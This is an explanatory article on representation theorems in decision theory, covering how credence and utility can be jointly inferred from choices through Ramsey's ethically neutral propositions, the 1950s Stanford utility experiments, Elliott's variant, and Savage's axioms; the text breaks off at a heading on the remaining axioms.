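# Representation theorems and the joint identification of credence and utility from choices

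## Why can a choice not reveal a belief and a desire separately?

Representation theorems are among the central results of decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. They show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the agent chooses as if they had assigned numbers to how likely each event is and how good each outcome would be, then picked the option with the highest average goodness, weighted by likelihood. Frank Ramsey sketched a result of this kind in 1926. Leonard Savage published the best-known one in 1954, and Richard Jeffrey followed with a different theory in 1965. Nobody can directly observe how strongly someone believes or desires something. Choices are easier to observe, and the theorems matter because they set out when, and how far, someone could infer beliefs and desires from them.

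### Preference, credence and utility

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), treat preference as a comparative attitude in which preferring A to B means considering A more desirable, or more choice-worthy, than B. Many economists have identified preference with choice itself, a view called revealed preference theory, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. On either view, a preference only ranks the options, so knowing that someone prefers tea to coffee does not tell us by how much.

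A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition or event, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, used 1 for full belief in a proposition, 0 for full belief in its opposite, and ½ for equal belief in both. He took degree of belief to mean, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on the belief, rather than how strongly they feel it, since people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of.

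Utility is a number representing how much an agent values an outcome. It need not track money or selfish pleasure; Ramsey allowed that a person might want other people's pleasure "or anything else whatever". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes beliefs and desires as having different directions of fit. A belief is true if it matches the world, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it.

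Subjective expected utility combines the two quantities. For each way the world might turn out, multiply the agent's credence in it by the utility of what the option would then bring, and add up the products:

expected utility of an option = Σ (credence in state *i*) × (utility of the option's outcome in state *i*)

Ramsey proposed as a law of psychology that people choose by this kind of expectation. He admitted that everybody had discarded the psychology behind it, but compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although physicists know it to be false. Most of what follows assumes that people follow this rule and asks what an observer could then learn from their choices.

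### The umbrella

A woman is leaving for a walk and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance that costs her 1 unit of utility, rain or no rain. If she leaves it at home she loses nothing on a dry day and loses *L* units if it rains. Write *c* for her credence that it will rain. The two expected utilities are then

- carry the umbrella: −1
- leave it at home: *c* × (−*L*) + (1 − *c*) × 0 = −*cL*

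Carrying is at least as good as leaving when *cL* ≥ 1.

Now suppose a neighbour sees her take the umbrella and assumes that she maximises expected utility. He can conclude that *cL* is at least 1, but very different states of mind meet that condition. She may think rain unlikely and hate getting wet (*c* = 0.1, *L* = 10), or think rain as likely as not and hardly mind a soaking (*c* = 0.5, *L* = 2). In both cases *cL* is exactly 1, so the two options tie and she may reasonably take either. If any of these four numbers were higher, carrying the umbrella would be strictly better. A credence of 0.9 with *L* = 1.2 would also fit her choice, as would a credence of 0.01 with *L* = 500.

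The neighbour can still rule out some combinations of *c* and *L*, such as *c* = 0.1 with *L* = 5. Since no credence exceeds 1, he can also conclude that *L* is at least 1, so a soaking is at least as bad for her as the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. But this conclusion about her desires depends on the assumption that she believes the umbrella will keep her dry.

More precise measurements of the same kind would not help the observer much. Suppose he offers the agent lighter and heavier umbrellas until he finds the exact nuisance, *n* units, at which she no longer cares whether she carries one. He then knows that *cL* = *n*, where *c* is her credence that it will rain and *L* is the utility she would lose by getting wet. But any credence above zero fits this equation if *L* = *n*/*c*, so he still can't determine either *c* or *L*.

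If he knew one factor he could calculate the other. Ramsey has an example of this. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The further he is willing to walk to ask, the less sure he must be of his road. At the greatest distance *d* that he would still walk, the disadvantage of the detour, *f*(*d*), equals the chance that he is on the wrong road multiplied by what he stands to lose by it. Writing *r* for the advantage of arriving at the right place and *w* for that of arriving at the wrong one, Ramsey obtains

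credence that the road is right = 1 − *f*(*d*) / (*r* − *w*)

Suppose the longest detour he would accept lowers his utility by 20 units. If the right destination is 100 units better than the wrong one, his credence is 0.8. If it is only 40 units better, the same detour implies a credence of 0.5. So we can use the formula to find his credence only if we already know his utilities.

A person's bets also depend on both her beliefs and her desires. The traditional way to measure her belief in something is to find the lowest odds at which she will bet on it. Ramsey thought this method fundamentally sound, but he noted that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, that some people enjoy the excitement of a bet and others dislike it, and that the offer itself may change the person's opinion. He compared the difficulty to "separating two different co-operating forces".

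### Belief–desire holism

The umbrella example illustrates belief–desire holism, the thesis that behaviour is evidence about beliefs and desires only jointly. In its simplest form, the thesis involves no numbers. McGinn also uses an umbrella to illustrate it in *Belief, Desire, and Action*. Someone who hates getting wet has no reason to carry an umbrella if she thinks it won't keep the rain off, and someone who thinks it will has no reason to carry one if she would enjoy a soaking.

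In *Problems of Rationality*, Donald Davidson (2004) states the problem in terms of quantities. An observer knows a person's simple preference, which is "the resultant of two unknowns", the person's degree of belief (credence) and the relative strength of their preferences among outcomes. Anyone who knew one of these could work out the other from the person's choices, but the observer begins with neither.

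Davidson's point concerns evidence. Jason Stanley's *"Assertion" and Intentionality* quotes a 1984 passage in which Robert Stalnaker makes a stronger claim, about what beliefs and desires are. For Stalnaker, a person desires something if she is inclined to act in ways that would generally achieve it if her beliefs were correct. She believes something if she is inclined to act in ways that would generally get her what she wants if that belief and her other beliefs were correct. Each definition mentions the other state. One can accept Davidson's point without accepting these definitions, for instance by holding that a credence is a brain state that sufficiently good neuroscience could one day measure separately from desires.

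An observer can make almost any hypothesis about what someone wants fit a single choice by adjusting what he supposes she believes. This holism can make explanations of action look empty, as if he could never be wrong. But the belief and desire he attributes to her must also fit her other choices, and some of those choices rule out pairs that fit the first.

Suppose the walker can choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry, and she picks the prize for dry weather. If she wants the prize, and wants it equally in either weather, then her credence in rain is at most 0.5. This holds whatever the prize is worth to her, because its value appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Together with the umbrella choice, this means that *L* is at least 2, which rules out the pair *c* = 0.9 and *L* = 1.2, even though that pair fitted the umbrella choice. Ramsey's solution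 uses this kind of cancellation, starting from a proposition that the agent thinks exactly as probable as its negation. The example doesn't refute holism, since the inference needed two choices and an assumption about how she values the prize. But it explains why philosophers thought that a large enough pattern of preferences might identify credence and utility separately, even though a single preference cannot.

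Davidson thought the problem had a further unknown, the meaning of the agent's words. An experimenter usually describes the options in words, and so assumes he knows what those words mean to the person choosing. Davidson wanted to drop that assumption and work out meanings, credences and utilities together, from facts about which of two sentences an agent would rather have true.

### Existence and uniqueness

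Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe the general form of the theorems. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, which vary from theorem to theorem, then there are a unique probability function (an assignment of credences that obeys the laws of probability) and a unique utility function that together give an expected utility ranking matching the agent's preferences. They add in a footnote that the functions are not quite unique, because the standard theorems leave some freedom in the utilities.

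A representation theorem has two parts. The existence part is that some credence–utility pair fits the preferences. The uniqueness part describes which other pairs also fit them.

A much simpler theorem, without credences, illustrates both the existence and uniqueness parts of a representation theorem. Numbers that put a finite list of options in the agent's order of preference exist exactly when the preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). If someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, no numbers fit their preferences, because A's number would have to be smaller than itself. When such numbers exist, they are far from unique, since any other numbers in the same order work equally well.

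Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function can represent the agent's credences, together with a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Whether this remaining freedom in the utilities is serious depends on what kind of scale utility is measured on.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Numbering the days of a month in order from coldest to warmest produces an ordinal scale. A higher number means a warmer day, and the numbers carry no other information. Ramsey's example was Mohs' scale of hardness, which puts diamond at 10 and the next hardest material at 9 without implying that the steps are equal.

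An ordinal utility is no use in the umbrella example, because its averages aren't meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry demonstrates this with two gambles. The first gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the second gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Relabelling the best outcome as 10 keeps the order of all four outcomes but changes the averages to 3 and 5. The second gamble now ranks higher, although nothing about the agent has changed.

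Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The two scales have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but the gaps between these three temperatures are equal on both. Scales like these are called interval scales. Comparisons between gaps are meaningful on them, but ratios are not, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. People's judgements alone can also produce an interval scale. Davidson mentions early psychological experiments in which people adjusted a tone until it sounded halfway between two others, and their settings consistently defined an interval scale.

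Utilities can have the same structure. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility ¾. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. Multiplying the first set of utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives the second. In general, you can multiply all the utilities by any positive number and add any number to them all, and the new utilities will fit the same preferences. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to positive linear transformation.

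The zero and the unit of utility are therefore conventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out, giving zero a meaning would require an argument that a particular option is worth nothing in a privileged sense. The numbers also do not allow comparisons between people. Two friends may share all the holiday preferences above, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

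Unlike utility, credence has a scale with two definite ends, certainty that a proposition is true and certainty that it is false. Certainty of truth could be 100 instead of 1, as when weather forecasters use percentages, but once both ends have numbers, the values in between are fixed. Changing the scale of utility doesn't affect credence. When the walker is exactly indifferent about taking the umbrella, her credence in rain equals the nuisance of carrying it divided by the loss from a soaking. Both are differences between utilities. Adding a constant to every utility leaves these differences unchanged, and multiplying every utility by the same number multiplies both differences by that number, so their ratio stays the same.

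| Utilities | Dry, no umbrella | Carrying the umbrella | Soaked | Credence in rain at which the options tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −1 | −10 | 0.1 |
| Original, doubled, plus 30 | 30 | 28 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Milder dislike of rain | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

These two kinds of freedom are different. Doubling the walker's original utilities is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and leaves her the same in every respect. Replacing them with a milder dislike of rain changes what she wants, and fits her indifference only because her credence has changed to compensate. Savage's theorem leaves the first, harmless freedom in place. The interesting question for any representation theorem, including Savage's, is what it takes to remove the freedom to trade desire against belief.

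### Three questions about a fitting pair

Some credence–utility pair fits the umbrella choice, but this is trivial, since nearly any single choice fits some pair. The existence of a pair that fits a whole set of choices becomes a demanding condition only as the set grows to include preferences that can conflict, as in the cycle above.

More than one pair of credences and utilities fits the umbrella choice, even if we ignore differences in the zero and unit of utility. With *c* = 0.1 and *L* = 10, the neighbour can fully explain the woman's choice, but she may still think that rain is as likely as not. It is easy to conclude from a pair that explains an agent's choices well that the agent has those beliefs and desires, but this doesn't follow, because another pair may explain the choices equally well.

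The uniqueness of the pair does not establish that it describes anything in the agent's mind. The theorems concern which pairs fit if we assume that the agent maximises expected utility, but a person could arrive at preferences that fit this pattern in some other way. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to representing a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

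## How did Ramsey measure desires first and beliefs second?

To separate credence from utility, Ramsey looked for a proposition for which an observer can establish the agent's credence without knowing how much she values anything. The observer can then measure her utilities from her choices between gambles on that proposition, and use those utilities to work out her credence in other propositions.

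Ramsey began with an imaginary agent who has no doubts. If an observer had "the power of the Almighty", and the agent believed this, the observer could offer her choices among all possible courses of the world and find out how she ranks them. But this ranking is only ordinal. Ramsey then supposed that she does have doubts, and offered her one world if a proposition *p* is true and another if *p* is false. Most later writers call such options gambles.

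An agent's ranking of gambles depends on her credences as well as her utilities. But as Elliott (2017) explains in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, whether the gap in value between two prizes equals the gap between two others should depend on her utilities alone. Ramsey therefore needed gambles in which her credences cancel out.

### A proposition as likely as not

Suppose an agent would like to win a holiday, and an observer offers her a choice between two gambles:

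- the holiday if *p* is true, nothing if *p* is false
- nothing if *p* is true, the holiday if *p* is false

If she prefers the holiday to nothing but does not care which gamble she gets, she must think *p* exactly as likely as not. Write *c* for her credence in *p*, *H* for the utility of the holiday and *N* for the utility of nothing. If she maximises expected utility, her indifference means that

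*cH* + (1 − *c*)*N* = *cN* + (1 − *c*)*H*

which rearranges to (2*c* − 1)(*H* − *N*) = 0. Since *H* and *N* differ, *c* must be ½. It makes no difference how much she wants the holiday, as long as she wants it.

This calculation assumes that the holiday is worth *H* to her whether *p* is true or false, which could easily be wrong. In Elliott's example, the prizes are a life with a puppy and a life with a kitten, and *p* is the proposition that puppies spread disease but kittens do not. The truth of *p* would affect how much someone wanted the puppy. In *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023) write the equation out in full, with a separate utility for each prize combined with the truth or falsity of *p*. The equation then has four utilities instead of two, and *c* = ½ no longer follows.

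Ramsey therefore required *p* to be ethically neutral, meaning that whether *p* is true makes no difference, in itself, to what the agent values. "Ethically" does not refer to morality here, because Ramsey used "good" and "bad" for whatever a person desires or is averse to. The usual examples are propositions about coin tosses and cards. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, suggests one about a dust storm on Mars, which affects nothing he cares about on Earth.

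### A scale of utility

Now let *p* be an ethically neutral proposition in which the agent has credence ½, and take any four prizes with utilities *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. Suppose she is indifferent between getting the first prize if *p* is true and the fourth if it is false, and getting the second if *p* is true and the third if it is false. Then

½*A* + ½*D* = ½*B* + ½*C*

The halves cancel, leaving *A* + *D* = *B* + *C*, or *A* − *B* = *C* − *D*. The first prize is better than the second by as much as the third is better than the fourth. Ramsey used this kind of indifference to define when two differences in value are equal.

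The simplest use of the definition is to find a midpoint. The zero and unit of utility are conventions, so we can give the holiday a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. Suppose the agent finds a book exactly as good as an even gamble that yields the holiday if *p* is true and nothing if it is false. The gap between the holiday and the book must then equal the gap between the book and nothing, so the book has utility 0.5. If she finds a pen exactly as good as an even gamble between the book and nothing, the pen has utility 0.25.

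The observer can continue in this way for as long as he likes. A prize that matches an even gamble between the holiday and the book has utility 0.75. He can also extend the scale beyond the original prizes. If the holiday matches an even gamble between a longer holiday and nothing, the longer holiday has utility 2. Bradley compares the finished scale to a ruler.

### From utilities to credences

Let *q* be any other proposition, for example that the local football team will win on Saturday, and write *c* for the agent's credence in *q*. The observer offers her a gamble with a better prize if *q* is true and a worse one if it is false, then finds a sure prize that she considers exactly as good as the gamble. By expected utility,

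u(sure prize) = *c* × u(better) + (1 − *c*) × u(worse)

Solving for *c* gives

*c* = (u(sure prize) − u(worse)) / (u(better) − u(worse))

If she is indifferent between the pen and "the holiday if *q*, otherwise nothing", her credence in *q* is (0.25 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.25. As with the umbrella, the credence would be the same if we chose a different zero and unit for the utilities.

Ramsey also had to assume that the measured credence would be the same whichever prizes the observer used. With a credence of 0.25 in *q*, the agent should value "the book if *q*, otherwise nothing" at 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If she instead values this gamble as much as the pen, the formula gives a credence of 0.5, and no single credence fits both of her answers. An observer can check for this failure by repeating the measurement with new prizes.

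Ramsey also argued that credences measured in this way obey the laws of probability. One law is that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. The gamble on *q* is also a gamble on not-*q*, with nothing as the prize if not-*q* is true and the holiday if it is false. With these prizes, the formula gives a credence in not-*q* of (0.25 − 1) / (0 − 1) = 0.75, which together with the credence of 0.25 in *q* adds up to 1.

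Another law Ramsey proved is that an agent's credence that *q* and *r* are both true equals her credence in *q* multiplied by her credence in *r* given *q*. He defined her credence in *r* given *q* by the odds at which she would bet on *r* if the bet were valid only when *q* is true. He distinguished this from the credence she would have in *r* after learning *q*, because learning *q* might, for psychological reasons, change her whole system of beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between "the book if *q*, otherwise nothing" and "the holiday if *q* and *r* are both true, otherwise nothing". Neither gamble gives her anything if *q* is false, so if *q* is true, getting the holiday only if *r* is true must be as good to her as getting the book. Her credence in *r* given *q* is therefore 0.5. The book gamble has utility 0.125, so the holiday gamble does too, and by the formula her credence that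 *q* and *r* are both true is 0.125, which equals 0.25 × 0.5.

Ramsey hoped to show in this way that probability theory is the logic of partial belief. But he assumed that people choose by expected utility and, as Bradley points out, offered little argument for this. Someone who rejects the assumption has no reason to accept what Ramsey derived from it.

Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, gives an example in which the assumption is false. Bob values every cent equally and believes that a certain coin is fair, but he dislikes risk so much that he will pay at most 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. Ramsey's formula wrongly puts his credence in heads at 0.1. The utility scale would also be wrong, because the sum that Bob finds as good as an even gamble is far from halfway between the two prizes. The test for credence ½ still works, because it compares one gamble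 with another instead of with a sure sum, and even a cautious person would rather have the better prize on the more probable side.

### The Stanford experiments

At Stanford University in the spring of 1954, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to measure utility in this way. In *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, Suppes (2006) recalls that he and Davidson used Ramsey's definition of equal differences extensively in their theoretical and experimental work of the 1950s.

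Ramsey's method first needs an event with credence ½. An ordinary die is not quite suitable, because people may have favourite numbers. In one experiment based on this method, the die had nonsense syllables on its faces instead of numbers. The subject assigned one prize to three faces of her choice and the other prize to the remaining three. If she did not care which three faces had the better prize, the event passed Ramsey's test.

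The subjects received two dollars of credit and chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of money. One gamble had both the largest and the smallest of four amounts as its prizes, and the other had the two amounts in between. Call the amounts *x*, *z*, *w* and *y*, from largest to smallest. For an expected utility maximiser with credence ½, choosing the gamble on *x* and *y* means that

u(*x*) − u(*z*) ≥ u(*w*) − u(*y*)

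This is Ramsey's definition with an inequality in place of an equation. It suits an experiment better, because an experimenter can observe which gamble a subject picks but will rarely find her exactly indifferent. Each choice gives an inequality, and the experimenter can look for utilities that satisfy all of them.

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, considered the separate measurement of utility and credence the most important difference between their theory and earlier ones. They were cautious about the results, describing the experiment as a test in "certain limited situations" and drawing conclusions only about some individuals. The small sums of money may also have caused trouble. Ramsey recommended small stakes to limit the effect of money's diminishing value, but he worried that people would not think carefully about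 trifles. The Stanford method does not assume that each extra cent is worth the same, so it avoids the problem with large stakes, but subjects may still not care about a few cents.

Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, extended the work to prizes other than money. They computed a subject's utilities using linear programming, a technique for finding the best solution to a set of linear inequalities, and then predicted her further choices from them. Prediction is a harder test than fitting because the utilities have to work for choices that weren't used to calculate them. *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility* later criticised the linear model for allowing a subject to choose an action that could turn out worse than another available action but never better.

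### Is any proposition ethically neutral?

Ramsey based his precise definition of neutrality on Ludwig Wittgenstein's logical atomism, the theory that every proposition is a combination of atomic propositions, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. An atomic proposition is ethically neutral for an agent if any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good for her. A compound proposition is neutral if all its atomic propositions are.

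Elliott discusses an objection by Jordan Howard Sobel, who doubted that anything meets this definition. Sobel did not care whether Dan Quayle, the former US vice-president, had an even number of hairs on his head. But in some possible worlds Sobel has bet money on it, and there he would care. Elliott replies that the definition compares worlds that differ only in one atomic proposition, so any bets must pay out the same in both. This seems right, but it defends the definition only for people who believe in atomic propositions, and few philosophers still do.

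Bradley defines ethical neutrality without atoms. A proposition *P* is ethically neutral if, for every proposition *Q*, the agent is indifferent between *Q*, *Q* together with *P*, and *Q* together with not-*P*. Elliott adds that *Q* must be compatible with both *P* and its negation. In Elliott's counterexample, *P* is that a tossed coin lands heads, and *Q* is that either the coin lands heads and you receive $100,000, or it lands tails and you get kicked in the shins. If you know that *Q* is true, you will care a great deal how the coin lands. A similar *Q* can be constructed for any proposition that could be either true or false, so nothing of interest is neutral on this definition.

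Bradley accepts that perhaps no proposition is truly neutral, but thinks that some come close enough for an idealised theory. Elliott answers that none comes close, since for any proposition we can find countless *Q*s like the one about the shins. I think both are right about different requirements. — 

No coin toss is neutral with respect to every proposition, but the measurement requires only one that is neutral with respect to the prizes on offer. A coin toss hardly affects the value of a holiday, a book or a pen. Sobel suggested weakening Ramsey's axiom so that each set of four outcomes could have its own neutral proposition.

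This is enough for an experimenter with a die and a few prizes, but it helps less with Ramsey's larger aim of explaining what a degree of belief is. Elliott asks whether someone for whom no proposition is neutral would then have no degrees of belief, which would be hard to accept.

### Prizes that do not fit their conditions

Ramsey's use of whole possible worlds as prizes causes a further difficulty. A complete world settles whether *p* is true, so nobody can receive a world in which *p* is true on condition that *p* is false. But the test for credence ½ attaches the same prize first to the truth of *p* and then to its falsity. Ramsey noticed this and added in a footnote that the worlds in this test must be vague enough to be compatible with both.

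To measure other credences, Ramsey required the better prize to include the truth of *q* and the worse prize to include its falsity. Suppose *q* is the proposition that it will rain all week at the holiday resort, and the agent's credence in *q* is 0.5. The holiday has utility 1 when the weather is left open, but a wet holiday has utility only 0.6. She therefore values "the holiday if it rains all week, otherwise nothing" at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An observer who uses 1 as the better prize's utility will conclude that her credence is 0.3, but one who uses 0.6, the utility of a wet holiday, will get the correct answer of 0.5.

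With this requirement *q* does not have to be neutral, which is a strength of the method. But Ramsey also had to assume that for any level of value there is a world at that level in which *q* is true, and another in which it is false. Bradley shows that the proof of the laws of probability needs this assumption, and argues that the assumption is inconsistent with Ramsey's framework of complete worlds. He replaces it with the principle that for any propositions *P* and *Q* there is some *R* such that *P* and *R* together are as good as *Q*, which he calls conditionalism. However bad something is on average, we can imagine circumstances in which it would not be bad. This is easy to accept for a mild misfortune, such as a week of rain, but harder to accept for an extreme one, such as the death of everyone you love.

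Richard Jeffrey raised a different objection, that making an offer believable can change the beliefs the observer wants to measure. To take a gamble on sunshine if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails, the agent must believe that someone can control the weather, and convincing her of that would change her other beliefs. Ramsey had made the same complaint about ordinary betting. Bradley answers that the observer can ask her which gamble she would prefer if such gambles were reliable, without persuading her that they are. This method requires her to reflect on her preferences and report them, so it no longer relies on observed behaviour alone, and it works only for agents who can understand the question.

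### What Ramsey left unproved

Ramsey listed eight axioms, the first of which is that there is an ethically neutral proposition with credence ½. Others make differences in value behave like differences between numbers, or ensure that there are enough prizes to construct the scale, such as one midway between any two values. He hardly explained the last two, an axiom of continuity and an Archimedean axiom, which usually rules out prizes that are infinitely better than others. He also assumed that an agent who passes the test for credence ½ with one pair of prizes would pass it with every pair, but Elliott notes that this axiom is not in the list.

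Ramsey stated that his axioms let an observer match values with real numbers, but he did not prove this. He thought working out the details would give false precision to a theory that was only roughly true.

Bradley supplies much of the missing argument. He replaces Ramsey's worlds with propositions, which makes the continuity axiom unnecessary, and states the other axioms as conditions on preferences between gambles. He then uses these preferences to order the differences in value, and argues that the ordering has an algebraic difference structure. Any such structure has a numerical scale, unique except for the choice of zero and unit, by a standard theorem that derives from Otto Hölder's work. Bradley believes that Ramsey knew Hölder's work, but Suppes thinks that unlikely.

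One of Ramsey's axioms is that if a first gap in value is at least as large as a second, and the second at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third. In his system, this obvious-sounding rule is a claim about preferences among six different gambles. Bradley sees no reason to accept it except that it makes talk of differences in value meaningful. He concludes that Ramsey's axioms are better read as conditions under which measurement is possible than as rules a rational person must follow.

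### Elliott's theorem without neutral propositions

Elliott found a way to keep Ramsey's method without ethical neutrality. Where Ramsey attached the same two prizes to *p* in both orders, Elliott uses different prizes that are equally good. Take two good outcomes, each with utility *x*, and two bad ones, each with utility *y*. The proposition *p* is true in one good outcome and one bad one, and false in the other two. The agent compares these gambles:

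- the good outcome that includes *p* if *p* is true, the bad outcome that includes not-*p* if it is false
- the bad outcome that includes *p* if *p* is true, the good outcome that includes not-*p* if it is false

If the agent is indifferent, then *cx* + (1 − *c*)*y* = *cy* + (1 − *c*)*x*, and *c* is ½ as before. Every prize is now compatible with its condition. It does not matter if she cares about *p*, because the utilities *x* and *y* already include whatever difference *p* makes. Elliott changes the definition of equal differences in the same way.

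Elliott replaces the neutral proposition with an assumption that there are enough equally good outcomes. For any two worlds, there must be a proposition with credence ½ that is true in some world as good as the first and false in some world as good as the second. In his defense of this assumption, Elliott imagines a fair coin that someone tossed long ago and far away, with no bets on it and no effect on history. A world in which it landed heads seems exactly as good as an otherwise identical world in which it landed tails. He admits that some worlds might not be exactly as good as any other, but expects that a weaker theorem would still hold, with some utilities and credences left undetermined or confined to a range.

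This is much easier to believe than Ramsey's first axiom, since a coin toss may matter enormously in some worlds as long as it does not in others. Some of Elliott's other axioms are also strong. For instance, every gamble must be exactly as good as some world, which requires infinitely many worlds. Like Ramsey, he must also assume that the credence formula gives the same answer for all prizes.

If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, her credences are unique, and her utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. But her credences need not obey the laws of probability. She could be more confident that it will be wet and windy than that it will be wet. Elliott rules this out with an extra condition on her preferences, and uses another to make her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Making her credences fully additive, so that her credence that one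 or the other of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of her credences in each, would take considerably more.

Elliott regards this freedom as an advantage, because ordinary people's credences probably break the laws of probability. But it means giving up Ramsey's argument that anyone whose beliefs he can measure must obey those laws. The theorem also covers only gambles with two outcomes, so an agent who satisfies its conditions may still choose badly when there are three. And it assumes she has preferences among infinitely many gambles on complete possible worlds, which no one could describe to her in full.

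## How does Savage's theorem derive one probability from preferences?

Ramsey measured an agent's utilities first and used them to work out her credences. Savage's theorem of 1954 reverses the order. An observer first finds out which events the agent thinks more likely than others, then turns this ranking into exact credences, and measures her utilities last. The observer does not need to start from an ethically neutral proposition, and the options can have any number of outcomes. But he has to know her preferences among a much larger set of options, including many that nobody could carry out.

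### Acts, states and consequences

In Savage's theory, a state describes a way the world might be, including everything relevant to the decision except what the agent does. A consequence is something that may happen to her as a result. An act assigns a consequence to every state. An event is a set of states. For example, the event "it rains on Saturday" is the set of all states in which it does.

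One of Savage's examples is a man who has to finish making an omelet. His wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, is still in its shell. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018), set out his options like this:

| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
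| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |

The table contains no probabilities or utilities. Savage started from preferences among acts only, and he counted every way of filling in a row as an act, including rows that no method of cooking could produce. Unlike Ramsey's worlds, Savage's consequences can be paired with any state.

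Savage stated seven axioms, P1 to P7. P1 requires the agent's preferences among acts to be complete and transitive. In the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defends transitivity by introspection. Whenever he noticed that he preferred *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt about as uncomfortable as if he had caught himself in a contradiction. When he looked at the three preferences together, at least one of them disappeared.

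Completeness is harder to defend. Lehmann (2014), in *Generalized Qualitative Probability*, objects that someone with little information may be undecided between acts A and B, and between B and C, but not between A and C. Savage suggested testing for indifference by adding a tiny bonus to either act, which should settle the choice if the person is indifferent. Someone torn between two careers may still be torn after one employer offers her an extra ten dollars, in which case her indecision isn't indifference. Savage considered allowing acts that a person cannot compare, but guessed that this would prove "a blind alley".

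### The sure-thing principle

A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property, and thinks the result of the next presidential election matters to its value. He asks whether he would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and decides he would. He decides the same for the Democrat. So he buys, although he does not know who will win. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle, and knew of no other rule of decision, except perhaps P1, that people accept so readily.

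Savage's axiom P2 replaces the sure-thing principle with a condition on preferences among acts, because the principle refers to what the agent would prefer if she knew something, and his theory had no definition of knowledge. Suppose two acts have the same consequences outside some event. P2 requires that the agent's preference between them not change if we replace those shared consequences with any others, as long as they are still the same for both acts.

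For example, suppose two raffle tickets both give a pen if it snows and different prizes if it doesn't. If the agent prefers the first ticket, she should still prefer it after the organisers change the snow prize on both from a pen to a holiday. Both tickets give the same snow prize, so however much she values it, it gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

P2 lets an observer define which of two acts the agent prefers *given* an event without waiting for her to learn that the event has happened. He gives the two acts the same consequences outside the event and sees which she prefers. If she is indifferent between every pair of acts that differ only within an event, Savage calls that event null, and the theorem will give it probability zero. P2 also partly explains why expected utility is a sum, since the contribution of an act's consequences in one event doesn't depend on its consequences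 in the others.

### Keeping prizes and events apart

P3 and P4 are meant to separate desire from belief. A constant act has the same consequence in every state. An agent prefers one consequence to another if she prefers the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second. P3 requires her to rank the two consequences in the same order given any event that is not null.

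Savage discussed an apparent counterexample to this. Someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. He prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic would not be near water. Savage answered that the consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and that owning a bathing suit is not really a consequence. He thought that if we describe consequences fully enough, no event will change how the agent ranks them.

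P4 requires that the agent's ranking of events not depend on the prize. Suppose she would rather win a book if it rains than if the local football team wins. If she prefers both the book and the holiday to nothing, she should also prefer winning the holiday if it rains to winning it if the team wins. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, call this axiom the independence of beliefs from tastes.

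If an agent maximises expected utility and values the prize equally in every event, the prize's value cancels when she compares a bet on *A* with a bet on *B*, as it did when the walker chose between the same prize for rain and for dry weather. She therefore prefers the bet on *A* exactly when she thinks *A* is more probable.

P4 can fail if the prize is worth more in one event than in another. If the prize is a new umbrella, someone might prefer to bet on rain even if she thinks dry weather is more likely, because she would have no use for an umbrella on a dry day. If the prize is money, she would bet on dry weather. This violates P4, which requires her to prefer the same bet whatever the prize. An observer who offered only umbrellas would wrongly conclude that she thought rain more likely. Savage would again reply that the consequence is staying dry in the rain, rather than owning an umbrella.

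### The remaining axioms

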